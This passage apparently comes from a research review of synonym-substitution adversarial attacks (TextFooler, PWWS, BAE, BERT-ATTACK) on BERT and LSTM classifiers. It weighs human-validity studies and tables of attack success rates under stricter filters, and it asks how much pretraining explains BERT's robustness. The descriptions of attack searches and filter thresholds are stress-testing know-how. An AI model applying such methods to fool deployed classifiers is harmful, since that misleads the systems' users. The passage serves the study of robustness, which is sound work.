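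The original and altered versions received the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. The average similarity was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. If these figures are right, counting every disagreement on SNLI as a real change of the correct label would raise BERT's accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to about 17%.

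Jin and colleagues also described three kinds of error in TextFooler's output but did not count them. Some replacements matched the wrong sense of a word, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Others, such as "motorcycle" for "biking", broke the grammar. The third kind, such as "girl" for "kid", is harmless in most film reviews but can change the correct label in NLI.

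### Why ratings of whole sentences miss a wrong word

An MR review has 20 words on average, and TextFooler changed about three of them to fool the LSTM. The two versions therefore share about 17 words, so a judge who compares them as wholes will tend to call them similar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, with an example from TextFooler's attack on BERT. The original review said that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the 13 words in the full sentence are the same, but most readers would probably call the new version negative, as BERT did.

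An average similarity score can hide replacements that change the meaning. A score of 0.91 could mean that, of 100 texts, 91 were similar and nine dissimilar, or that 82 were similar and 18 ambiguous. The attack is also more likely to make bad replacements than a random choice of synonyms would be, because it keeps whichever candidate most lowers the probability of the correct label. If one candidate reverses the sentiment, an accurate model will lower that probability more for it than for the others, and the attack will choose it.

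### Asking about the change itself

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether an attack's changes to a text preserved its meaning. TextFooler's attacks on BERT, using texts from IMDb, Yelp and MR, averaged 3.28, and an older genetic-search attack on an LSTM averaged 2.70. Both fell short of the average of 4 that they counted as success. An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts.

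Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied word replacements one at a time in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They attacked BERT on AG news and short Yelp reviews with four programs: TextFooler, Li and colleagues' BERT-ATTACK, Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE, and PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet without further filtering. Crowd workers judged 100 replacements from each program, shown in short text fragments with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each replacement from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved.

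| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 | Successful attacks estimated to be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column is calculated from q, the share of replacements that are valid. An altered text keeps its meaning only if every replacement does, so if validity is independent from one replacement to the next, a text with n replacements is valid with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.24, that is 24% for one replacement, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues averaged this probability over the numbers of words the attacks changed, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the AG texts, so by this estimate it found a valid rewording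 that fooled BERT for about 3.4% of them.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption overstates the share of valid attacks, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But valid replacements may also cluster in certain texts, which would raise the share. If every text had three replacements and all the valid ones fell in the same texts, 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. The ratings are also noisy. In a trial run, many workers accepted pairs such as "good" and "bad", and the researchers had to add test questions and a clearer explanation. The figure of 4% is therefore rough, but even at 24%, about three in four of TextFooler's successes would have changed the meaning.

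### Checking the replacements against a dictionary

Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet instead of human judges to check substitutions in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" could replace it. "Urge" is a synonym only when "recommend" means to push for something, but PWWS does not distinguish between these senses.

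Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 AG news texts that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words, 20% of them with a synonym in the right sense and 75% with a synonym in the wrong sense. Most of the other replacements were different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. An automatic tool decided which sense each original word had, and such tools make mistakes. A word can also suit its context without appearing in WordNet's list. Still, the result is close to that of Hauser and colleagues, whose workers accepted 13% of PWWS's replacements in context.

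Chiang and Lee collected the 30 words closest to each replaced word in the set of vectors that TextFooler uses. On average, 0.2 of them were synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 were synonyms in the wrong sense, 1.6 were other forms of the word, and the remaining 27 were none of these. TextFooler filters its candidates before using them, so these numbers don't describe its final choices, but the filters were weak. The sentence encoder gave almost the same similarity score for synonyms as for antonyms. Similarity between word vectors separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it was much worse at telling the right sense from the wrong one, with a score of 0.63 where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter 1.

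### The same label but a different meaning

People can often tell whether a review is positive even if some of its words no longer make sense. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested sentiment and meaning separately. They ran nine attacks on DistilBERT, using film and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, and showed the altered reviews to 378 people. The participants labelled some of these without seeing the originals, and compared others with their originals, rating from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

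Participants gave the right label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were right on 74.8% of the texts from PWWS, 71.1% from BERT-ATTACK, 63.5% from Zang and colleagues' swarm attack and 55.4% from BAE, and guessing would give 50%. TextFooler's average rating for preserving the meaning was only 2.47, but this was still the third highest of the nine. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled mild and heavy edits equally, so these averages may differ from those for an attack's usual output.

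Their results reconcile much of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues were right that TextFooler rarely changes the label of a review, but it often changes the meaning, as their critics said. The next table shows the four studies' average ratings of TextFooler's texts, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Question to the judges | Rescaled rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Is the altered text similar to the original? | 0.91 (MR), 0.86 (SNLI) |
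| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Does the altered text preserve the meaning? | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does this one replacement preserve the meaning? | 0.41 |

The studies used different texts and judges, so the exact order of their ratings means little. But Jin and colleagues' ratings are far from the others, probably in large part because the studies asked judges different questions.

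BERT lost most of its lead over the LSTM when Zang and colleagues combined the swarm search with replacements from HowNet. If people misread more than a third of the texts altered by the swarm attack, many of the changed answers behind that result may not have been errors.

### Attack success under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, from 0.5 in the program they started with, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. They also raised the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98 and rejected any edit in which the grammar checker found a new error. The table gives attack success rates against BERT in percent and average ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the meaning was kept.

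| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | not rated | not rated |

The limit on word similarity lowered the attacks' success rate the most. Without it, the rate went back up to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Without the limit on sentence similarity, the rate was between 23% and 45%. The grammar check made almost no difference.

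Hauser and colleagues corrected TextFooler's sentence check so that it compared every version with the original text instead of the previous version. At the original limits, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With a word limit of 0.8 and a sentence limit of 0.9, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%.

These low rates don't measure how often BERT fails on valid rewordings, because strict limits also remove valid edits. Hauser and colleagues criticised Morris and colleagues' thresholds on these grounds, since workers in Hauser's study had accepted many replacements with lower similarity. Chiang and Lee found that the word vectors place different forms of the same word closer together than true synonyms, so a high similarity threshold favours changes of tense or number. The grammar checker misses many of these changes, and reported only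 about one error per text when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form. Much of what passes the strict filters is therefore ungrammatical text rather than paraphrase, though Chiang and Lee did not measure attack success under better filters.

### What remains of the attacks

Some valid edits do fool BERT. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a review advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive, although any reader would understand the new version. If BERT starts with 86.0% accuracy on MR, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment, a success rate of 10.6% leaves it with about 77%. That is far above the 11.5% that TextFooler left, but still a real loss from very small edits. A better search, the genetic one, raised the success rate only to 12.0% under the same filters.

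The true figure for valid rewordings could also be higher. When TextFooler stops at an invalid version, a valid one might have worked too. The strict filters exclude most of the ways a person would reword a sentence. The crowd workers who wrote ParaNLU's paraphrases changed whole phrases and added details, which a search for single synonyms cannot do.

People labelled the reviews TextFooler altered almost as accurately as the originals, so DistilBERT's errors on them were usually real mistakes, even when the altered sentence was no longer a good paraphrase. Hauser and colleagues' word counts suggest that such mistakes happen partly because the replacement words are rare in the fine-tuning data. The median word that TextFooler removed from the Yelp reviews appeared 4,240 times in BERT's fine-tuning data, and the median replacement appeared 19 times. Pretraining on billions of words should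 teach a model the meaning of words that are rare in the labelled examples, so these failures are evidence against the idea that pretraining made BERT robust to unusual wording.

However, BERT could learn to handle many of these words. Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned it on extra copies of the training texts in which they had randomly replaced up to 40% of the words with similar ones. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp, and accuracy on unaltered texts stayed about the same.

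### Validity checks in newer work

Researchers who propose attacks now sometimes use a language model to judge the altered texts. *Q-FAKER* (2025) combines automatic measures, ratings from ChatGPT and the opinions of four people on label, meaning and naturalness. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o assessed texts from five attacks on BERT that use only the model's final answer, not its probabilities. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly. On a score designed to show whether an attack had succeeded by altering the meaning, the five attacks got between 61% and 66% on the same dataset. A language model costs less than human judges, but if it mislabels an altered review, only a human reader can tell whether the edit changed the meaning or misled the judge as well.

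*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) takes a safer approach by checking the altered text before running the attacks, although its attacks used a language model to rewrite whole claims instead of replacing individual words. Annotators checked 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers dropped every technique that preserved the correct label in 80% of cases or fewer and ran their experiments on the remaining 15, which preserved it in 90% of cases on average. Studies of synonym attacks could likewise measure how often each source of replacements yields valid text before attacking any model with it.

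### LSTM and BERT under the same filters

Most of the criticism concerns BERT alone, so it doesn't show whether invalid edits made BERT look better or worse than the LSTM. TextFooler's similarity scores suggest that they may have made BERT look worse. On all seven of Jin and colleagues' datasets, the texts that fooled BERT were less similar to their originals than the texts that fooled the LSTM-based models. The scores were 0.57 for BERT and 0.63 for the LSTM on AG, and 0.74 and 0.79 on Yelp. If similarity tracks validity, a larger share of BERT's failures than of the LSTM's came from invalid edits. Hsieh and colleagues' human labels suggest the opposite, since they matched the original labels more often for the reviews that fooled BERT, but the attack in that study was not limited to synonyms.

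A direct test requires attacks on both models under the same strict filters. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran such attacks in *Searching for a Search Method*, although their aim was to compare search methods. They attacked BERT Base and an LSTM on MR and Yelp, using ten search methods and three sources of replacement words. They always required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original text by one of two automatic measures. For replacements from word vectors, they also required a similarity of 0.9 between the two words. The table gives attack success rates for two of the search methods.

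| Replacements | Search | MR, LSTM | MR, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Greedy | 38.4 | 20.6 | 53.0 | 39.5 |
| Word vectors | Particle swarm | 39.0 | 21.8 | 54.9 | 47.2 |
| WordNet | Greedy | 74.2 | 59.4 | 80.0 | 63.2 |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 76.6 | 65.4 | 84.4 | 74.9 |
| HowNet | Greedy | 87.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 93.2 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 89.0 | 82.4 | 98.8 | 96.6 |

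The attacks fooled BERT less often than the LSTM in all 60 combinations of search method, replacement source and dataset. In the table, the gap is smallest with HowNet, whose replacements are the loosest. Under the greedy search, the gap with HowNet is 9.0 points on MR and 5.0 on Yelp, compared with 13.5 to 17.8 points with word vectors or WordNet. Invalid edits therefore don't explain BERT's advantage over the LSTM. If anything, loose replacements hid part of it by pushing both models towards complete failure.

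Whether strict filters increase BERT's advantage over the LSTM depends on how we measure it. In Jin and colleagues' experiment on MR, TextFooler fooled the LSTM 1.1 times as often as BERT. Under Yoo and colleagues' greedy search with word vectors, the ratio was 1.9. But the share of answers that survived the attack was 3.5 times as large for BERT as for the LSTM in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and only 1.3 times as large in Yoo and colleagues'.

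Yoo and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the altered texts, and their filters were looser than those of Morris and colleagues, so some of the remaining successful attacks are probably invalid too. Their SNLI results cover only BERT, so the near-tie between BERT and the LSTM-based models on NLI still depends on TextFooler's original filters. On that task, Jin and colleagues' judges gave a different label to 15% of the altered pairs they checked.

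## What part of the difference pretraining explains

BERT beat the LSTM baselines on most robustness tests, but pretraining is only one of the differences between them that could explain why. For each difference, the table lists the comparison that would isolate it and the tests on which researchers have made that comparison, at least roughly.

| Difference | Comparison that would isolate it | Tests with such a comparison |
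|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The same transformer with pretrained and with random starting weights | Sentence pairs with shared words |
| Amount of pretraining text | The same transformer pretrained on more and less text | Human paraphrases |
| Architecture | A transformer and an LSTM, neither pretrained beyond word vectors | One-word attacks, sentence pairs with shared words |
| Size | Two sizes of one model with the same pretraining | Natural shift, sentence pairs with shared words |
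| Reading sentences together | Networks with and without links between the two sentences | Word-scrambled pairs |
| Accuracy | Models that score equally on ordinary test data | Film reviews, question answering |
| Tokenization | The same network on whole words and on word pieces | None of the studies above |

Experiments that hold the architecture fixed suggest that pretraining made answers more consistent across human paraphrases, with the fastest gains in the first 100 million words of pretraining text. For synonym attacks, only one small experiment separates the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

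### Accuracy and the amount of text

Hendrycks and colleagues considered two simple explanations for the smaller generalization gaps of pretrained transformers. One is that these models are just more accurate, which they called flawed because higher accuracy doesn't directly shrink the gap. The other is the amount of training text, which isn't enough on its own because GloVe learned from far more text than BERT.

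Their tables support the point about accuracy. On questions about CNN articles, BERT Large was 14 points more accurate than BERT Base (67.2% against 53.2%), but it lost slightly more accuracy on Daily Mail articles (7.4 points against 6.6). After training on IMDb, the GloVe LSTM and BERT Base were almost equally accurate on IMDb, but the LSTM lost more than twice as much accuracy on SST-2, so BERT Base's smaller loss can't be a by-product of its accuracy on IMDb.

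But accuracy explains a good deal of the difference elsewhere. In Miller and colleagues' question-answering tests, well over half of BERT Large's advantage over BiDAF was predictable from the models' SQuAD scores. Higher accuracy also raises the minimum possible paraphrase consistency. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that accuracy isn't enough to explain the smaller gaps, but it can still explain part of them.

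Comparing GloVe with BERT doesn't show whether more text helps a network that learns from it in every layer, because the two differ in learning method as well as amount of text. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that more text helps such a network, citing RoBERTa's smaller gaps, although RoBERTa's training differed from BERT's in other ways too. They also suggested that predicting hidden parts of the input makes models more robust, but their evidence came from experiments with images.

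### Transformers without pretraining

None of the thirteen models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was a transformer with random starting weights. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compares BERT Base trained from its pretrained weights with BERT Base trained from random ones, averaging five runs of each. Both versions were trained on the same labelled examples and have the same architecture, size and tokenization.

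Their tests measure whether a model judges a pair of sentences by the words they share. In HANS, an NLI test, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. "The manager saw the tourists" doesn't follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. The other test uses *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" are paraphrases. For this test Tu and colleagues trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs of questions from a question-and-answer website. The table gives accuracies in percent. The figures for ESIM, an LSTM-based network, come from earlier papers.

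| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base, random start | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, pretraining raised BERT Base's accuracy by 12.6 points. Without pretraining, BERT's architecture, 110 million weights and word pieces gave no advantage over the LSTM. On MultiNLI, the randomly initialised BERT was 10 points less accurate than ESIM. Perhaps 393,000 labelled examples are too few to train a network of that size, and ESIM also had pretrained word vectors.

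Pretraining didn't help on PAWS. All these models scored far below the roughly 70% accuracy a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", because they accepted most pairs with the same words. The randomly initialised BERT did slightly better than the pretrained one, but probably only because it answered "not a paraphrase" more often, even for real paraphrases.

With the same pretraining, the larger BERT scored 8.9 points higher on HANS than the smaller one, and the larger RoBERTa scored 3.0 points higher than its smaller version. Size may therefore explain some of the differences between pretrained models on this test, although BERT Large had no such advantage on the natural distribution shifts that Hendrycks and colleagues studied.

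For synonym attacks, the closest comparison is Hsieh and colleagues' experiment with one-word changes to Yelp reviews, which included a small BERT without pretraining. The synonym attack succeeded 21 points less often against the full BERT than against the LSTM. The small BERT achieved 12 points of that reduction without pretraining, and the other 9 reflect both pretraining and a larger network. With only 100 reviews, each of these two differences has a standard error of four to six points, so the split is approximate. When the attack could choose any replacement for the most influential word, the small BERT resisted it almost as well as the full one, so architecture accounted for nearly the whole difference.

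This experiment allowed one change per review, and researchers didn't repeat it with a search like TextFooler's. Jin and colleagues' tests and the comparisons on ParaNLU and PaRTE didn't include a randomly initialized transformer.

### Recurrent networks with pretraining

ELMo allows the opposite comparison because it is an LSTM pretrained on unlabelled text. If pretraining were the main cause of robustness, a question-answering model built on ELMo should recover much of BERT's advantage. Among the studies above, only Miller and colleagues report robustness results for ELMo. On Amazon reviews, a version of BiDAF with ELMo and an added self-attention layer lost 4.3 fewer points than plain BiDAF.

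Most of that improvement follows from higher accuracy. The version with ELMo scored 8.7 points higher on SQuAD, and by Miller and colleagues' line, that alone should make its gap 3.1 points smaller. This leaves 1.2 points unexplained, compared with 3.5 for BERT Large. Pretraining therefore helped a recurrent reader on new kinds of text mostly by making it more accurate overall. However, the added self-attention layer may account for some of the gain, and none of the tests of synonym attacks or paraphrase consistency included ELMo.

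### RoBERTa with more and less pretraining

The most direct test of pretraining's effect on paraphrase consistency varies the amount of pretraining text and keeps the rest of the procedure nearly fixed. Srikanth and colleagues ran this test on five RoBERTa models. Four came from *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and were pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. The fifth was the public RoBERTa Base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned all five with the same settings, for two passes over the same δ-NLI examples, and tested them on ParaNLU's human paraphrases.

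Accuracy and consistency both rose with every increase in pretraining, and consistency grew fastest between 1 million and 100 million words. Phrasing accounted for a shrinking share of the variation in the models' correctness up to 100 million words, after which the share stayed about the same. Srikanth and colleagues published these results as curves, without the underlying numbers.

If the share due to phrasing is s, the earlier formula becomes

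P_C = 1 − 2s·A(1 − A).

With s fixed at 40%, for instance, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% raises consistency from 83.2% to 87.2%. Pretraining beyond 100 million words therefore still made answers more consistent, but only by about as much as we would expect from the gain in accuracy. The benefit specific to wording came from the first 100 million words, about a three-hundredth of RoBERTa Base's pretraining data, so *large-scale* pretraining mostly improved accuracy on these tasks.

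The experiment has some weaknesses. The model pretrained on 1 million words has 45 million parameters and the others have 125 million, so the first step in the series changes model size as well as the amount of pretraining data. The public RoBERTa Base was pretrained on news and web pages as well as encyclopedia articles and books. The series includes no LSTM and no model without pretraining. Srikanth and colleagues also chose the ParaNLU problems by the confidence of a larger RoBERTa, and this selection may affect models in the series differently even after the correction. Still, no other experiment on human paraphrases comes as close to isolating the effect of pretraining.

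They also fine-tuned a fully pretrained RoBERTa Large on 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of each dataset. The full sets contain 75,200 examples for δ-SNLI, 65,300 for δ-SOCIAL and 28,300 for δ-ATOMIC. Accuracy rose with more examples, but consistency fell. Models trained on 5% or less of the data gave every problem the same answer, which made them perfectly consistent but only about 50% accurate. As models learned to tell the problems apart, they also began to give different answers to some paraphrases of the same problem.

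This decline doesn't mean that labelled examples make a model fragile, because the starting point was a model that had learned nothing. A more useful comparison is between a RoBERTa Large trained on one source and a RoBERTa Large trained on all three together, for which Srikanth and colleagues do give figures:

| Source | Consistency, one source | Consistency, all three | Corrected, one source | Corrected, all three |
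|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | 74.8 | 78.0 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| δ-ATOMIC | 76.2 | 80.7 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| δ-SOCIAL | 74.3 | 77.7 | 91.9 | 87.7 |

For δ-ATOMIC, training on all three sources meant six times as many labelled examples. Consistency rose by 4.5 points without the correction for sampling and fell by 0.3 points with it. The uncorrected figures probably favour the combined model, because the researchers had picked problems on which the single-source models were unsure. More ordinary labelled data thus brought little or no gain in consistency. Labelled data that deliberately varies the wording can do more. Hauser and colleagues added reworded copies of the training texts, which cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT.

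### Learning from a few counterexamples

When a shortcut fits the training data as well as the pattern the dataset's makers intended, a model can learn either. To study how pretraining might help, Warstadt and colleagues pretrained models and examined which of the two they learned, and whether that changed with the amount of pretraining.

They generated 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one always occurred together in training. In one task, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no sentence labeled 0 had either. The test sentences had one feature without the other, so the model's answers showed which feature it had learned. The score runs from −1, when the answers always follow the superficial feature, to 1, when they always follow the grammatical one.

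In control tasks, most of the models could detect both grammatical and superficial features even after little pretraining, except for two grammatical features that took about 100 million words to learn. But when the training data fit either kind of feature, only RoBERTa Base relied on the grammatical one with some regularity, and it still often relied on the other. The smaller models relied on the superficial feature.

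The researchers then replaced a few training sentences with counterexamples, in which the superficial feature pointed to the wrong label:

| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the model switched to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Never fully, up to 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already partly switched at 0% |

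In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is ten sentences. Pretraining therefore taught the models both how to detect features and which ones to prefer, and they needed far more text to learn the preference.

Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in real datasets. Only 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples (under 0.2%) contradict the rule that a second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there, but the pretrained models learned from them. When Tu and colleagues removed examples with high word overlap that did not fit the rule, accuracy on HANS fell. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored near chance, like the models without pretraining. RoBERTa Large was affected slightly less. Removing the same number of random examples did not change the pretrained models' accuracy.

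BERT also needed longer fine-tuning to learn from these few examples. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stopped improving after about three passes over the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study with a shorter fine-tuning schedule reported 53.8% on HANS for BERT Base, while Tu and colleagues reported 62.5%. Robustness comparisons can therefore understate the benefit of pretraining if fine-tuning stops when ordinary accuracy levels off.

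It is less clear whether this mechanism explains paraphrase consistency. Srikanth and colleagues found that giveaway words did not account for most of RoBERTa's changed answers on ParaNLU. Consistency also rose fastest below 100 million words of pretraining, when models were still learning to detect features and relied on superficial ones unless the training data contradicted them. This suggests that the early gain came from learning to detect features. But real training data does contain counterexamples, and when they made up 1% of the data, even the models pretrained on 10 million words had switched to grammar. That shift could also have contributed to the gain.

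### Word-scrambled sentence pairs

PAWS seems to provide a good example of a pretrained model learning from a few counterexamples. In QQP, two questions with the same words in a different order are usually paraphrases, and only about 200 such pairs are not. To supply more counterexamples, Zhang and colleagues swapped words within sentences and translated other sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

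Trained on QQP alone, BERT classified 33.5% of the PAWS question pairs correctly, and a bidirectional LSTM classified 34.8% correctly. Adding 11,988 PAWS pairs, about 3% of the combined training set, raised BERT's accuracy to 85.0% and the LSTM's to only 57.6%. But DIIN, a network with GloVe vectors and no other pretraining, reached 83.8% in the same experiment.

Zhang and colleagues classified the networks by whether they represent each word in the context of its sentence and whether they compare individual words across the two sentences. The networks' results match these abilities much more closely than they match pretraining.

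| Network | Context within sentence | Comparison across sentences | Questions, QQP only | Questions, QQP + PAWS | Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | No | No | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| BiLSTM | Yes | No | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| ESIM | Yes | No | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| DecAtt | No | Yes | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| DIIN | Yes | Yes | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| BERT Base | Yes | Yes | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

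The figures are accuracies in percent. For the Wikipedia pairs, the researchers trained and tested the networks on PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia sentences. Only the two networks with both abilities do well on either set. On the questions, BERT beats the BiLSTM by 27 points and DIIN beats it by 26, though DIIN has 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million. The difference between DIIN and BERT is within sampling error for a test set of 677 pairs. BERT has a clearer lead in the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off between the two labels. BERT scores 83.1 on this measure and DIIN scores 77.8.

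BERT's 1.8-point lead on the 8,000 Wikipedia test pairs is probably real. It nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues first trained every network on 656,000 further pairs labelled by a simple rule, after which BERT scored 91.9% and DIIN 91.8%. The weaker LSTM networks improved more from this extra training, with the BiLSTM gaining 9.7 points and ESIM 14.7, compared with 1.5 for BERT.

BERT's gain over the LSTM on PAWS is poor evidence for the effect of pretraining, because a network that compares the sentences word by word can learn the same distinction from the same examples. BERT may still have needed its pretraining to learn it, since when trained from random weights it did worse than ESIM on MultiNLI and QQP. Training a randomly initialised BERT on the PAWS pairs would settle this, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues report doing so.

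PAWS also measures something close to the opposite of paraphrase robustness. Most of its difficult pairs look alike but differ in meaning, so a model has to change its answer when the word order changes. A model that ignored word order would fail PAWS, but its answers would stay the same when a paraphrase only reordered the words.

### Larger and newer models

If pretraining drives robustness, more pretraining should keep improving it. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5 models. The study can show how robustness varied with model size, but it can't isolate the cause, because the models also differ in architecture and pretraining method, and there is no model without pretraining for comparison.

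Robustness to natural shift improved most clearly. For 14 pairs of training and test sources, at least one model exceeded 90% accuracy on the training source and lost at most three points on the test source. A small model was enough for most of these pairs. Sentiment classification and NLI had few unsolved shifts left, but paraphrase identification models still lost a lot of accuracy on almost every new source.

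The best of the models trained on QQP reached 50.9% on PAWS questions, compared with 42.6% for RoBERTa Base in Tu and colleagues' tests. The largest models have about a hundred times as many parameters as RoBERTa Base, but they did worse than always answering "not a paraphrase".

Progress on HANS was uneven. The best scores on its three parts were 98.9% for shuffled words, 71.2% for a second sentence that is a grammatical unit of the first, and 70.3% for one that is an unbroken run of words from it. RoBERTa Base had already reached 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9% in Tu and colleagues' experiment. (Gupta and colleagues also list an overall best score of 98.9%, which the scores on the three parts can't produce if the parts are of similar size.)

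The quality of the labelled data seems to matter at least as much as scale. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, the model's accuracy on each part of HANS stayed close to its accuracy on WANLI. The WANLI accuracy was only 78.3%, which may partly explain the small gap. But the result agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that models learn to avoid a shortcut mainly from training examples that contradict it.

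Gupta and colleagues also ran 53 small tests of skills needed to recognise duplicate questions, such as handling synonyms and negation and ignoring irrelevant changes. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary QQP questions, but their averages on the small tests were as low as 51%. Scores generally rose with model size within each family, then levelled off well short of 100%. On some tests a larger model scored at least 10 points lower than a smaller one from the same family. On seven tests no model exceeded 60%. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, did no better than T5.

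Later research on large language models, such as *Same Question, Different Words*, still finds that models are sensitive to wording. These studies measure the sensitivity that remains after extensive pretraining. They can't show how much pretraining removed, because they have no comparable model without pretraining.

Synonym attacks also kept their high success rates by the usual measure. Gupta and colleagues found that TextFooler fooled GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 94.9% of the MultiNLI pairs the model had classified correctly. Jin and colleagues reported rates of about 90% for BERT Base and ESIM on the same dataset. The ranking of the three models is uncertain because the implementations differ and Gupta and colleagues attacked only 100 examples, but the attack clearly still worked on the larger model.

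Gupta and colleagues argued that such rates are too high. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered text also kept its correct label, as judged by GPT-4, and got past a detector they had trained on TextFooler's output. By this count, TextFooler succeeded against GPT-2 XL on only 6% of the pairs. For three of the five attacks they tested on MultiNLI, GPT-4 judged that the correct label had changed in about 40% of the altered texts, although they estimated that GPT-4 was wrong 10–20% of the time. The drop to 6% therefore reflects both invalid edits and texts that the detector caught, and the detector is a separate model that does not depend on GPT-2 XL's pretraining.
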